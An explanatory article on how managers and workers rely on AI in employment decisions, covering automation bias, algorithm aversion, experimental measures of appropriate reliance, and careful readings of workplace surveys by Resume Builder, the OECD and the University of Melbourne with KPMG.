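# How managers and workers rely on AI in decisions about work

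## What relying on AI at work means

Employers use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide whom to hire, promote, pay more or dismiss, and to forecast sales and plan stock. Workers use it for their own tasks, and some take instructions from it. Researchers say a person relies on AI when its output determines or changes the person's decision. They began studying reliance long before chatbots, with autopilots, control rooms and statistical forecasts. They worried then, as they do now, about people following a machine when they shouldn't and ignoring it when they should follow it.

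A sales manager has to decide whether to promote one of her account executives to team leader. The company's personnel software, which holds his sales figures, past reviews and colleagues' feedback, recommends promoting him. If she expects the recommendation to be sound, perhaps because the last few were, she trusts it. She may also compare it with his reviews or ring someone who has worked with him. This is scrutiny, the work a person does to check AI output. If she signs the promotion form and the recommendation had some part in her decision, she has relied on it.

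*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and they are vulnerable. This attitude influences what people intend to do, and so what they do, but other factors can intervene. An operator may trust a machine and still leave it off because they lack time or because starting it takes more effort than it saves. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) notes that someone with little trust in a system may also have to rely on it anyway. The sales manager might doubt the software but sign anyway, because departing from it means writing a justification to head office.

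Scrutiny varies separately from both. She can read every document and then accept the recommendation, or accept it unread. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) reviews earlier research which found that agreeing with an AI's conclusion can make people scrutinize its reasoning less. So if she already wanted to promote him, she may be less likely to notice that the recommendation relies on sales from a territory he took over in a good year.

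### Four outcomes

Suppose we could know whether the employee would make a good team leader. The AI's recommendation is then right or wrong, and the manager accepts or rejects it.

| | Manager accepts | Manager rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Recommendation is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Appropriate reliance on AI means accepting its output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-reliance means accepting wrong output, and under-reliance means rejecting right output.

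These definitions cover only the manager's decision, not how she reached it. Under them, if the software is right 90% of the time, a manager who accepts all its advice unread shows appropriate reliance 90% of the time. Some researchers find that too generous. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used this looser definition and ten used a stricter one, which defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. The stricter definition excludes cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because agreement doesn't show that the person can tell right advice from wrong.

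Promotion decisions are also hard to evaluate because, although everybody sees when a promoted employee fails, nobody learns how a rejected one would have done. Laboratory studies avoid this problem by using tasks with a known correct answer, called the ground truth.

People reject right advice and accept wrong advice in the same experiments. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested advice from AI that draws on more than one kind of data. Participants followed right advice 69.9% of the time when it came without an explanation and 74.6% of the time with one. They corrected wrong advice only 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one. Which error is more common depends on how often the AI is right. At the rates without explanations, people given 100 recommendations, 90 of them right, would reject about 27 right ones and fail to correct 6 wrong ones. If only 50 were right,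 they would reject 15 and fail to correct 30. The two errors would be equally common if the AI were right about two-thirds of the time. These estimates assume that people treat a good system and a poor one alike, which is doubtful. In a question-answering study, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), under-reliance was the larger problem. Participants missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from the AI and followed it into error on 1.7%.

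### The forms AI output takes in management

Reliance on AI is harder to recognise when the software scores or ranks people, as hiring software often does, than when it recommends a promotion. A manager who interviews only the top ten of 300 ranked applicants has relied on the ranking to rule out the other 290.

A chatbot gives its advice in sentences, usually with reasons. The manager can check those reasons, whereas a bare score gives her none. But a well-written paragraph may also make her feel that the reasons have already been checked.

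An AI summary of a job interview or a year's work may not recommend anything, but a manager still relies on it when she judges the person from the summary without reading the transcript or records. If the summary omits a client that an employee won back in March, she can't tell from the text that anything is missing.

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate or discipline workers. The software's output goes straight to the worker as an instruction, such as the next delivery address or the next shelf to pick from. "Accepting" and "rejecting" describe the worker's position poorly, since a worker who refuses may lose pay or the job.

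In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared several of these forms in a classroom game in which 69 participants managed the stock of a product. In one version, participants saw an order quantity from a standard stock formula and then entered an order. In another, the quantity came from a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, which was given the formula's output, and participants also read the model's reasoning. In a third, the model placed the orders itself and participants could offer strategic guidance every four periods. A company could describe all three as keeping a human in the loop, although in the third the human no longer decides any order.

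### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion over contrary evidence. The idea comes from aviation research in the 1990s by the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, who distinguished two errors that result from it. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system fails to flag it. In a commission error, the person follows a wrong directive without checking it or despite evidence against it.

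*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students did simplified flight tasks. Half had a computer aid that prompted them about events, and the other half had only gauges and a map. On six events that the aid failed to flag, the students who had it missed 2.44 on average, while the others missed 0.18. On six other events, the aid gave a directive that the other instruments contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these six wrong directives, although they knew that the instruments were always accurate and the aid was not. They relied on the aid this heavily even though they underestimated its accuracy, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%.

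These were undergraduates earning course credit, but *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, found automation bias in experts as well as novices, and in teams as well as individuals. It concluded that training and instructions do not prevent the bias. The 2026 figures on uncorrected advice suggest a similar pattern with newer AI, but participants who fail to correct wrong advice may not know the answer, whereas Skitka's students had it on a gauge in front of them.

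Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject advice from an algorithm that one would accept from a person. In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 forecasting studies, on matters such as academic performance and parole violations, and found that statistical rules beat human judges. An analysis of 136 studies in 2000 found that the rules outperformed people by 10% on average, yet people still preferred human forecasts. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, named the tendency and traced part of it to people judging an algorithm's mistakes more harshly than a person's. For example, a driver may stop using a GPS after it chooses a bad detour, but shrug off making the same mistake without it. Their participants played admissions officers and forecast how well business-school applicants would do, a task similar to hiring. In all their studies, the algorithm was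 better than the human forecasters. A manager who rightly ignores a poor scoring tool is not averse to algorithms in this sense.

One person can show both tendencies, following a system while it runs smoothly and dropping it after a visible mistake. But she is unlikely to be good at watching it closely for errors. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why, using industrial plants and flight decks where an operator supervises automatic controls. Skills fade without practice, so an expert who has only been monitoring may have become a novice by the time something breaks. Even a highly motivated person can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Making the operator keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And the company installed the controls because they do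 the job better than the operator, yet it asks the operator to judge whether they are doing it well.

Much of this applies to the sales manager. If she stops reading personnel files in full because the recommendation usually suffices, she gets worse at reading them, and it is her job to check the recommendation. Bainbridge suspected that the first automated plants relied on skills that their operators had learned by running plants manually and that later generations would lack. Managers who have never assessed anyone without a summary could lack the skills to do so. The limit on attention applies less well, since a promotion decision takes days and the manager can open the records whenever she likes.

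Bainbridge also objected to an arrangement common in warehouse work, in which a computer gives instructions and a person merely carries them out. She argued that the computer could drive a more reliable device directly.

### Why a person and an AI can do worse than the better of the two

In experiments, people working with AI do better on average than people working alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. An employer who keeps a manager in the decision may therefore get a worse result than the better of the two would produce alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely scores in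 a group spread), but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. For generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, gathered 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier set. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35.

A person who accepts every recommendation gets the same score as the AI. Each wrong recommendation she corrects adds a point, and each right one she rejects takes a point away. The pair beats the AI only if she corrects more wrong recommendations than she rejects right ones.

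Vaccaro and colleagues illustrated this in 2024 with two tasks that had the same experimental design. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%, so people's overrides (final decisions that departed from the AI's recommendation) lowered accuracy by four points on net. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI alone was also right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%. The proposed explanation is a hypothesis that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to doubt the AI. The pooled results fit this hypothesis, since the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations where people were better than the AI, and did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was better.

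Skitka's flight task showed the same pattern. The aid was right on 88 of the 100 events. Students who had it handled 88.67 correctly, about five more than the 83.68 for students without it. They did barely better than the aid alone, though their instruments would have let them get all 100 right.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) observes that when a person and an AI together outperform the person alone but not the AI alone, this suggests that the person relies on the AI too little. But it also matters which recommendations the person follows, not only how many. Suppose software is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no recommendations and a manager overrides ten. Her rate of reliance looks perfect because it matches the software's accuracy. But if the ten recommendations she overrides were all correct, the pair gets 80 right, while the software alone would have got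 90.

The inventory game went better. Participants who read the language model's recommendation and reasoning averaged a normalised profit of 0.534, compared with 0.482 for the model alone and 0.466 for participants with only the formula. They stepped in when the model made mistakes, such as failing to recognise that a shipment had been lost. But participants who could only offer occasional guidance averaged 0.464, no better than the model alone. The study covered one classroom and three sets of demand data, and a stronger model might leave people less to correct. In the 2026 analysis, too, results were better where the person and the AI handled different parts of a job, although those comparisons do not establish cause.

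Reports that AI improves managers' decisions often compare managers who have it with managers who don't. That comparison can show an improvement even when the manager's review makes the software's recommendations worse. If the review is meant to catch errors, the manager and the software together have to do better than the software alone. There are other reasons to keep a person in charge. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that the comparison with unaided people is useful where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, and a dismissal may well be such a case. An employer that keeps the manager for those reasons shouldn't claim that she also makes the decisions more accurate unless it has kept the software's original recommendations and checked them against her final decisions.

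## How experiments measure reliance

An employer can compare the software's recommendations with its managers' final decisions, but it can't tell how many decisions the software changed, because a manager who approves a recommended promotion may have wanted to promote that person anyway. Most experiments avoid this problem by asking participants to answer before they see the AI's answer. Participants then see it and either keep or change their own. The researcher compares the first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer with the correct one.

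Psychologists call this design the judge–advisor system. The participant is the "judge" because she makes the decision. Psychologists first used the design to study how people take advice from each other. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* lists early tasks such as guessing the year the Suez Canal opened and someone's weight from a photograph. Researchers later replaced the human advisor with an AI.

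Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, ran a typical version in Japanese with online workers. In one task, participants read a short profile of an American from census data of about 1994, listing details such as age, education and occupation. They predicted whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year and rated their confidence. Then they read an AI's prediction with a short explanation, showed they had read the explanation by picking out the details it highlighted, made a final prediction and rated their confidence again. Each participant did this 50 times.

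### A hundred decisions

Suppose a recruiter reads the files of 100 people a company hired some years ago and judges whether each stayed for at least a year. The company knows the answers. An AI answers the same questions.

| Recruiter's first answer | AI's answer | Cases | Recruiter's final answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 58 | 58 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | 6 |
| Wrong | Right | 22 | 11 |
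| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **100** | **75** |

The recruiter keeps her answer whenever the AI agrees with it. They disagree in 34 cases, and she switches to the AI's answer in 17 of them. Her final accuracy is 75%, compared with 70% alone and 80% for the AI alone. If she had switched whenever the AI was right and never when it was wrong, she would have reached 92%, since both were wrong in only eight cases.

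Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures that use only the disagreements. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases, among those where the person was first wrong and the AI right, in which she switched. Relative self-reliance is the share, among those where she was first right and the AI wrong, in which she held firm. For the recruiter:

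relative AI reliance = 11 / 22 = 50%

relative self-reliance = 6 / 12 = 50%

These scores show no ability to tell right advice from wrong. She switched in half of the disagreements where the AI was right and in half of those where it was wrong, so she would have done as well by tossing a coin. Her accuracy rose only because the AI was right in 22 of the 34 disagreements, so even random switching would help more often than it hurt. On yes-or-no questions, a person is telling right advice from wrong only if the two scores add up to more than 100%.

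In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, 200 online participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Among those who saw the AI's verdict without an explanation, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance 71.9%. Schemmer and colleagues took the high self-reliance as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But participants gave up their first answer in about 28% of the cases where they were right and the AI wrong, and in about 30% of those where they were wrong and the AI right, so they resisted wrong advice mainly because they resisted most advice. The two reliance figures add up to 101.5%, and a sum of 100% would mean that people switched equally often whether the AI was right or wrong. Participants whom Tsuchiya and Baba gave a single AI adviser were slightly better at telling right advice from wrong on two tasks out of three. Their figures add up to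 108% for predicting income, 109% for predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, and 98% for predicting whether someone would want a second date.

Suppose a recruiter's final answer matches the AI's in 83 of 100 cases, but in 66 of those she had already given the same answer herself. The AI changed her answer in only 17 cases, so saying she "followed the AI" 83% of the time would overstate its influence. Tsuchiya and Baba found a similar gap in real data. When people had a single adviser, their final predictions matched the AI's in 80% to 86% of cases, depending on the task, but they switched to the AI's answer in only 33% to 54% of disagreements. These averages imply that people initially disagreed with the AI in about three cases out of ten, so it changed roughly 10 to 16 predictions in every 100.

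The number of switches doesn't determine accuracy either. With 17 switches the recruiter could have finished anywhere from 63%, by taking all 12 of the AI's wrong answers and five of its right ones, to 87%, by switching only to right ones. She finished 17 points below a perfect 92%, losing five points by switching too seldom and 12 by switching in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* divides losses in a similar way, but compares people with a rational decision-maker instead of a perfect one. That is fairer, because some errors can't be detected from the information available. It also counts payoffs instead of right answers, so a serious mistake can weigh more than a minor one. The paper's reanalysis of an earlier hotel-review experiment found that two ways of presenting the advice led to similar losses from relying on it too much or too little, but different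 losses from failing to tell when to rely on it.

### When nobody records the first answer

Some experiments show the AI's answer together with the case and record only the final decision. Scored this way, the recruiter looks quite different. She ended up with 69 of the AI's 80 right answers (86%) and 14 of its 20 wrong ones (70%), so a researcher would conclude that she accepts nearly everything and misses most of the AI's errors. But she had already reached 58 of the 69 right answers on her own, and had made the same mistake without help in eight of the 14 wrong ones. Schemmer and colleagues argue that it also matters ethically whether AI advice led someone to a wrong decision or she would have got it wrong anyway.

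The correction rates in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, whose participants judged used-car prices, are also based on final decisions, so they don't show how many participants would have misjudged the same cars without advice.

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) shows that acceptance and accuracy are only loosely connected. If an AI is right 70% of the time, a person can reach a final accuracy of 70% whether she accepts 40% of its recommendations or all of them. The paper also describes two hypothetical kinds of explanation that each raise accuracy from 50% to 60%. With the first, the share of recommendations people accept falls from 50% to 30%, and all the ones they accept are right. With the second, people accept 90%, and every override is a mistake. An employer that looked only at accuracy would think the two worked equally well, although the first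 group has learned to recognise good advice and the second has mostly stopped overriding the AI.

Schoeffer and colleagues nevertheless chose to study decisions in which people see the AI's recommendation together with the case. In many real decisions, people make no independent judgement beforehand, and asking them for one may change what they do next, because they tend to stick to an answer they have already given. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* lists this tendency, known as anchoring, among the reasons why people give advice too little weight. Another is that they know their own reasons for an estimate but not the adviser's.

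Experiments that ask people for their own answer before showing them the AI's may underestimate how much people rely on AI at work. A manager who opens a personnel file with the AI's recommendation at the top has no earlier answer to defend. But if she agrees with the recommendation, researchers can't tell whether it persuaded her. They have to choose between a setting that resembles work and one that lets them measure the AI's effect.

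Recording first answers also lets researchers study who switches to the AI's answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) looked at 206 trials in which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's. The more confident people were in their first answer, the less likely they were to switch, with each additional unit of confidence associated with 42% lower odds of switching after allowing for whether the person and the AI were right. The study had only 27 participants, and the researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance.

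### Estimates and forecasts

When the answer is a number, people can move part of the way towards the advice. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a manager expects to sell 200 units next month, the AI forecasts 300, and she settles on 230. The weight is 30 / 100 = 0.3. It would be 0 if she stayed at 200 and 1 if she adopted the forecast. Some people overshoot the advice, which gives a weight above 1. According to *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, this happens in about 6% of cases in the literature, and researchers commonly count those weights as 1. If the AI also forecasts 200, the formula divides by zero, so researchers exclude the case. As with yes-or-no answers, they cannot measure how much advice influenced someone who already agreed with it.

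*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people, from a search for studies in early 2020, before chatbots were in wide use. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards the adviser's recommendation when the adviser's description suggested poor advice, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice. People's beliefs about the adviser were the only factor that independently predicted the overall weight people gave to advice. Age, gender and culture made no difference.

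Bailey and colleagues treat a weight of 0.5 as rational, because the average of two independent estimates is usually more accurate than one. By that standard, people take too little advice. But the standard fits advisers who are about as good as the person they advise. A manager should move more than halfway toward an AI's forecast if its forecasts are much better than hers, and barely move if they are much worse. A weight of 0.3 could therefore be too low or too high, and the formula can't show which, because it doesn't include the true figure. An average can also hide differences in behavior that would matter to an employer. A group averages 0.3 if everyone moves 30% of the way, and also if three people in ten adopt the advice outright and the rest ignore it.

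### Choices that decide what a result means

Researchers often want an AI that makes more mistakes than a good one would, since they can't study how people handle errors that hardly ever occur. Some simulate the AI with advice they prepare themselves, as in seven of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's 2026 review. Others use a real system and select the cases. Schemmer and colleagues' model judged 86% of hotel reviews correctly, but they selected reviews so that it was wrong on half of those participants saw. Otherwise a participant judging 16 reviews would have seen about two errors, too few to measure self-reliance. But advice that is right half the time on a yes-or-no question is no better than guessing, so it is sensible to ignore it. The low relative AI reliance in that experiment is therefore a poor guide to how people would treat the same model in ordinary use.

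The advisers in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment were simple statistical models, each chosen because it was right in exactly 35 of the 50 cases. A language model, GPT-4o, wrote the explanations, so participants read fluent prose from one system about a prediction made by a much cruder one.

Of the 22 studies in the review, 20 recruited laypeople, mostly through crowdsourcing sites, and 45% set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. Tsuchiya and Baba included unfamiliar tasks partly because earlier research suggested that people conform more in them. Their Japanese-speaking online workers, for example, had little basis for guessing what an American clerk earned in the 1990s. A manager deciding about her own staff knows things that the software doesn't, and Vaccaro and colleagues' combined results suggest that people improve on an AI mainly where they are the better judge. Laypeople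 in unfamiliar tasks may therefore look less able to correct an AI than a manager would be. But professionals don't necessarily check more carefully, since automation bias affects experts too.

Schemmer and colleagues paid €5.83 for taking part and 12 cents for each right answer, so a participant who got all 16 right earned an extra €1.92. Small bonuses like this give people some reason to think, but not much. Raees and Papangelis cite research in which people accepted fewer wrong answers when a mistake would matter more to them, for example when it might mean sending an unprofessional email to their boss rather than mislabelling the mood of a tweet. A manager who is hiring has far more at stake than a small bonus, but she may not find out for a year that she made a bad hire, and she has other work to do. She also doesn't have to prove that she has read the AI's explanation. Tsuchiya and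 Baba's participants did, so their results come from people who had at least looked at the advice.

Experiments also usually show everyone the advice, though at work people can leave it unopened. In some rounds of a forecasting experiment, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) let participants either type in a code before time ran out to see one AI's forecast or go ahead without it. This separates people who didn't want the advice from those who tried to get it and failed, two groups that a standard experiment would miss.

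Asking people for an answer before they see the AI's advice lets researchers compare each person's answers with and without it. But people who know help is coming may not try as hard as they would alone, and they might also change their minds on a second look without any advice. A control group that never sees the AI gives a cleaner comparison. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants chatted with either a person or a language model before making a real decision about donating to charity. They preferred the AI's advice, but donations in the two groups did not differ. A third group, which received no advice, donated about as much as the others, so there was no sign that either adviser had changed what people gave. Without that group, the results might have suggested that the AI was as persuasive as a human adviser.

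Many decisions about staff, like decisions about donations, have no correct answer, but researchers can still measure how far people move toward the advice they receive. In *Advice-Taking for Objective Face Age Estimates Relative to Subjective Face Trustworthiness Estimates*, participants judged the age of people in photographs and rated how trustworthy they looked from 0 to 100. For trustworthiness, the advice was the average rating from 199 earlier participants. Researchers can calculate the weight of advice for both judgments, but they can say that someone relied too much on the advice only for age, because only age has a true value.

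It isn't clear whether people rely on AI more or less when there is no right answer. Bailey and colleagues found that people gave more weight to advice on subjective or uncertain questions than on factual ones, as long as nothing suggested the adviser was especially good or bad. But *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites work suggesting that people are less willing to rely on algorithms for subjective tasks. Whether a candidate would "fit in" is a subjective question, so a figure from an income-prediction experiment may overstate or understate how much people rely on AI to answer it.

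### What researchers mean by over-reliance

Even figures from similar experiments may not be comparable. Raees and Papangelis found no agreement on how to measure appropriate reliance, and there is none on how to measure over-reliance or under-reliance either. The recruiter's 100 decisions give four different results for over-reliance, depending on the definition used.

| Definition of over-reliance | Calculation | Result |
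|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted, as a share of all wrong advice | 14 / 20 | 70% |
| Right first answers given up for wrong advice, as a share of cases where only the person was first right (the complement of relative self-reliance) | 6 / 12 | 50% |
| The same mistakes, as a share of all first disagreements (a formula in Raees and Papangelis) | 6 / 34 | 18% |
| Accepting a larger share of advice than the AI gets right (Schoeffer and colleagues) | 83% − 80% | 3 points |

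All of these figures are calculated correctly. The 70% includes eight mistakes that the recruiter had already made on her own, which would matter to a company that wants reviewers to catch errors. The 50% shows how often she abandoned a right answer when the AI contradicted it. The 18% counts the same six mistakes but divides them by a total that includes the cases where the AI was right. The last figure measures only how many recommendations she accepts, not which ones.

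Two of the 22 studies used a third approach besides the looser and stricter definitions of appropriate reliance. It focuses on whether the AI's influence on a person is helpful or harmful. If someone switches from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, most researchers would call that appropriate reliance, but under this approach it is "beneficial over-reliance".

The studies also differ in what they measure. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 over-reliance and eight under-reliance. Ten reported relative AI reliance and nine relative self-reliance. Eight reported how often people's final answers agreed with the AI's, and eight reported how often people switched. Only one used the weight of advice. Twenty of the studies asked people for a first answer in at least one experiment, so many of them probably collected the data needed for measures they didn't report.

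Twenty also used questionnaires, asking people about things like their confidence or their trust in the system. What people say gives only a rough idea of what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on the AI did follow its advice more often, but their reports accounted for only 18% of the variation. Among Tsuchiya and Baba's participants with a single AI adviser, those who thought it more intelligent than themselves were not significantly more likely to switch, though each group had only 26 to 30 people. Some researchers confusingly use "trust" for both what people say and what they do. *In human–machine trust*, for example, calls the distance that people move towards advice a behavioural measure of trust.

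Raees and Papangelis also point out that nearly all these measures assume a fixed right answer and a choice between accepting and rejecting the AI's output, but often neither assumption holds for text from generative AI. A manager who keeps two paragraphs of a chatbot's draft appraisal and rewrites the third has partly relied on it, but none of the formulas can measure how much.

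## What surveys of managers and workers show

Experiments show how people treat advice on a set task, but not how many managers consult AI about their own staff or how often workers use its output without checking it. Researchers have mostly used surveys to find out. Companies with products to sell have also run surveys, and news outlets often repeat their results without the qualifications.

### The Resume Builder survey

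The much-quoted survey of managers comes from Resume Builder, a commercial website that helps people write résumés. It used the polling platform Pollfish to question 1,342 full-time managers in the United States in June 2025. According to Resume Builder, six in ten managers rely on AI in decisions about the people who report to them, and most of those managers use it to determine raises (78%), promotions (77%), layoffs (66%) and terminations (64%).

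The percentages for raises, promotions, layoffs and terminations cover only managers who use AI in decisions about their staff. About 65% of the managers surveyed used AI at work, and 94% of those used it in decisions about their staff, which makes 61% of all the managers surveyed, or about 820 people. If 78% of this group use AI to determine raises, then 48% of all the managers surveyed do so.

| | Managers who use AI in decisions about staff | All managers surveyed |
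|---|---|---|
| Use AI to determine raises | 78% | 48% |
| Use AI to determine promotions | 77% | 47% |
| Use AI to determine layoffs | 66% | 40% |
| Use AI to determine terminations | 64% | 39% |
| Let AI decide without human input often or all the time | 21% | 13% |
| Let AI decide without human input all the time | 5% | 3% |

News coverage changed the figures further. Axios' *Managers let AI assess raises, promotions, even layoffs, survey finds* reported that 20% of managers let AI make decisions without human input, omitting the word "often". Another 24% of the managers who use AI in decisions about staff sometimes let it decide without human input. HR Dive reported that six in ten managers use AI at work and that 94% of those use it in decisions about staff. Multiplying those numbers gives 56% instead of 61%.

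One of Resume Builder's headings wrongly states that one in four managers have replaced their direct reports with AI. Of the managers who use AI on staff, 46% had been told to assess whether AI could replace a position. Among those, 57% concluded that it could and 43% replaced the position. If the 43% refers to everyone told to make the assessment, 20% of managers who use AI on staff and 12% of all managers replaced a position with AI. If it refers only to those who concluded that AI could do the job, the shares are 11% and 7%. The figure closest to one in four is the 26% of managers using AI on staff who concluded that AI could replace a position, whether or not they acted on it.

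The survey shows that AI is present in many of these decisions, but even the corrected percentages don't measure how much managers relied on it. Axios noted that managers might be using it to organise material for performance reviews or asking ChatGPT whom to lay off next. A manager who has a chatbot tidy her notes before she settles a raise could truthfully answer that she uses AI to determine raises. HR Dive mentions that GoDaddy, an internet company, flags employees who may be eligible for promotion so that someone reviews them, which could give those employees more human attention.

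Nearly all the managers said they would step in if they disagreed with an AI recommendation. But a manager has to look at a case before she can disagree about it, and managers who often let AI decide without human input may seldom look.

The sample also leaves out many managers, such as shift supervisors without a college degree. Participants had to be at least 25, have a household income of at least $75,000, hold at least a two-year college degree and work at a company with more than 11 employees.

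### What official figures add

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) surveyed over 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States about algorithmic management. It published the results in *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (February 2025). According to a later OECD brief, *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, 90% of US managers said their firm had adopted at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The average was 79% in the four European countries, and 40% of managers in Japan said the same.

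These rates are mostly higher than Resume Builder's 61% because the OECD counted a much broader range of software. The OECD included tools that allocate shifts or record working hours, whether or not they use AI, and tools that collect data on workers without processing it. The managers were also describing what their firms provide, which they may not use themselves.

The OECD found that 35% of firms in the European countries it surveyed, 11% in Japan, and about 90% in the United States used evaluation tools, which set targets, rank workers, or reward or sanction their performance. Across all six countries, 23% of firms had tools to reward good performance and 14% had tools to sanction poor performance. Outside the United States, then, firms were more cautious about software that could harm a worker's pay or position than about software that assigns tasks.

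Among managers who use the tools, 60% thought their own decisions had improved, and they credited better information, greater speed and more autonomy. But nobody compared their decisions with a known right answer, and a faster decision can feel like a better one. Of the same managers, 28% said it is unclear who is accountable when a decision turns out wrong, and 27% said they can't follow the logic of the software's decisions or recommendations. Managers who can't follow the logic can still compare a recommendation with the employee's records.

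Nearly 90% of managers said their firm had at least one safeguard, such as guidelines, audits or a complaints channel. The OECD calls for research into whether these measures work.

### Two-thirds have relied on AI without evaluating it

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) is the largest survey to ask workers about checking AI output. It surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, of whom 32,352 were employed. A University of Melbourne team carried it out independently, with part of the funding from KPMG, a consulting firm that advises companies on AI.

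The team asked employees who use AI at work how often they had "relied on AI output without evaluating the information". They could answer never, rarely, sometimes, often or very often. The widely reported figure of 66% combines the 24% who answered "rarely" with the 42% who answered "sometimes" or more often. Since 27% of employees never use AI at work, the 66% amounts to about 48% of all employees, and the 42% to about 31%.

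The 66% would include both a worker who once pasted a chatbot's suggested subject line into an email without thinking about it and one who sends clients unchecked figures every day.

Gillespie and colleagues also asked how often employees verify the accuracy of AI output before using it, and 56% answered "most of the time" or "always". Another 66% figure, for employees who had at some point used AI output without evaluating it, overlaps with this group. If the same people answered both questions, at least 22% usually verify AI output but have also used it without evaluating it. These answers are compatible because one question is about a habit and the other is about any lapse from it.

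Coverage of the survey blurred the difference between having done something at least once and doing it regularly. In *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025), Melbourne Business School announced that many people "rely on AI output without evaluating accuracy (66%)", but that figure includes anyone who had done so at least once. Desmarais (2025) went further in the Euronews article *Almost half of workers that use AI on the job dont trust it*, writing that most employees admit they don't fact-check AI's results before using them at work. In the survey, a small majority said they usually do check.

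The other widely quoted result, that 56% had made mistakes in their work because of AI, uses the same scale. It combines the 25% who said this happened rarely with the 31% who said it happened sometimes or more often. Workers can report only the mistakes they know about, so someone who never checks may honestly report fewer than a careful colleague who keeps finding them. The 56% is therefore a poor guide to how many errors go uncaught.

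Results differ widely between countries. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG country summaries, 78% of employees who use AI in China had relied on its output without evaluating it, compared with 57% in Australia and 51% in New Zealand. The shares reporting mistakes were 73%, 59% and 46%. With about 1,000 respondents in each country, roughly 400 New Zealanders would have been employees who use AI. With samples of that size, the six-point gap in reliance between Australia and New Zealand could easily be chance, but the 27-point gap between China and New Zealand could not.

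That doesn't mean Chinese workers are more careless each time they use AI. More than nine in ten employees in China use AI at work, compared with about six in ten in New Zealand, and Gillespie and colleagues found that employees in emerging economies use it more often. Someone who uses AI every day has had far more chances to skip a check at least once than someone who uses it twice a year. Asking about people's last ten uses of AI would be fairer to heavy users.

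Employees with AI training were more likely than those without it to report careless or inappropriate use (63% compared with 46%), and the difference remained after the researchers allowed for how often people used AI. Trained employees were also more likely to say that they examine AI output critically most of the time (53% compared with 40%). Gillespie and colleagues suggest that trained employees may have formed bad habits before their employers wrote any rules, or that they may trust the technology too much. Training may also make people better at recognising their own lapses, so that they report more without committing more. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

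The same study found that university-educated and higher-earning employees were more likely to use AI at work. Resume Builder accepted only managers with a degree and a fairly high household income, so its figures may be high for American managers as a whole. Gillespie and colleagues also asked what mix of human and AI judgement people would accept in management decisions such as hiring, promotions and pay. The most common answer, chosen by 45%, was three-quarters human and one-quarter AI, while only 2% chose AI alone.

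### Checking one's own AI output and a colleague's

Two surveys from 2026 seem to contradict each other on how carefully workers check AI output. TechRadar's *This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem* reports on a Censuswide survey of 2,000 UK workers, commissioned by the training company O'Reilly. Only 24% verify an AI answer before going ahead, and 39% had acted on answers that turned out to be inaccurate or unsuitable. In April, the website Founder Reports surveyed 2,078 US workers through Prolific, a platform that recruits people for research. In its *AI in the Workplace Report* (2026), 77% said they review a coworker's work more carefully when they know AI was used.

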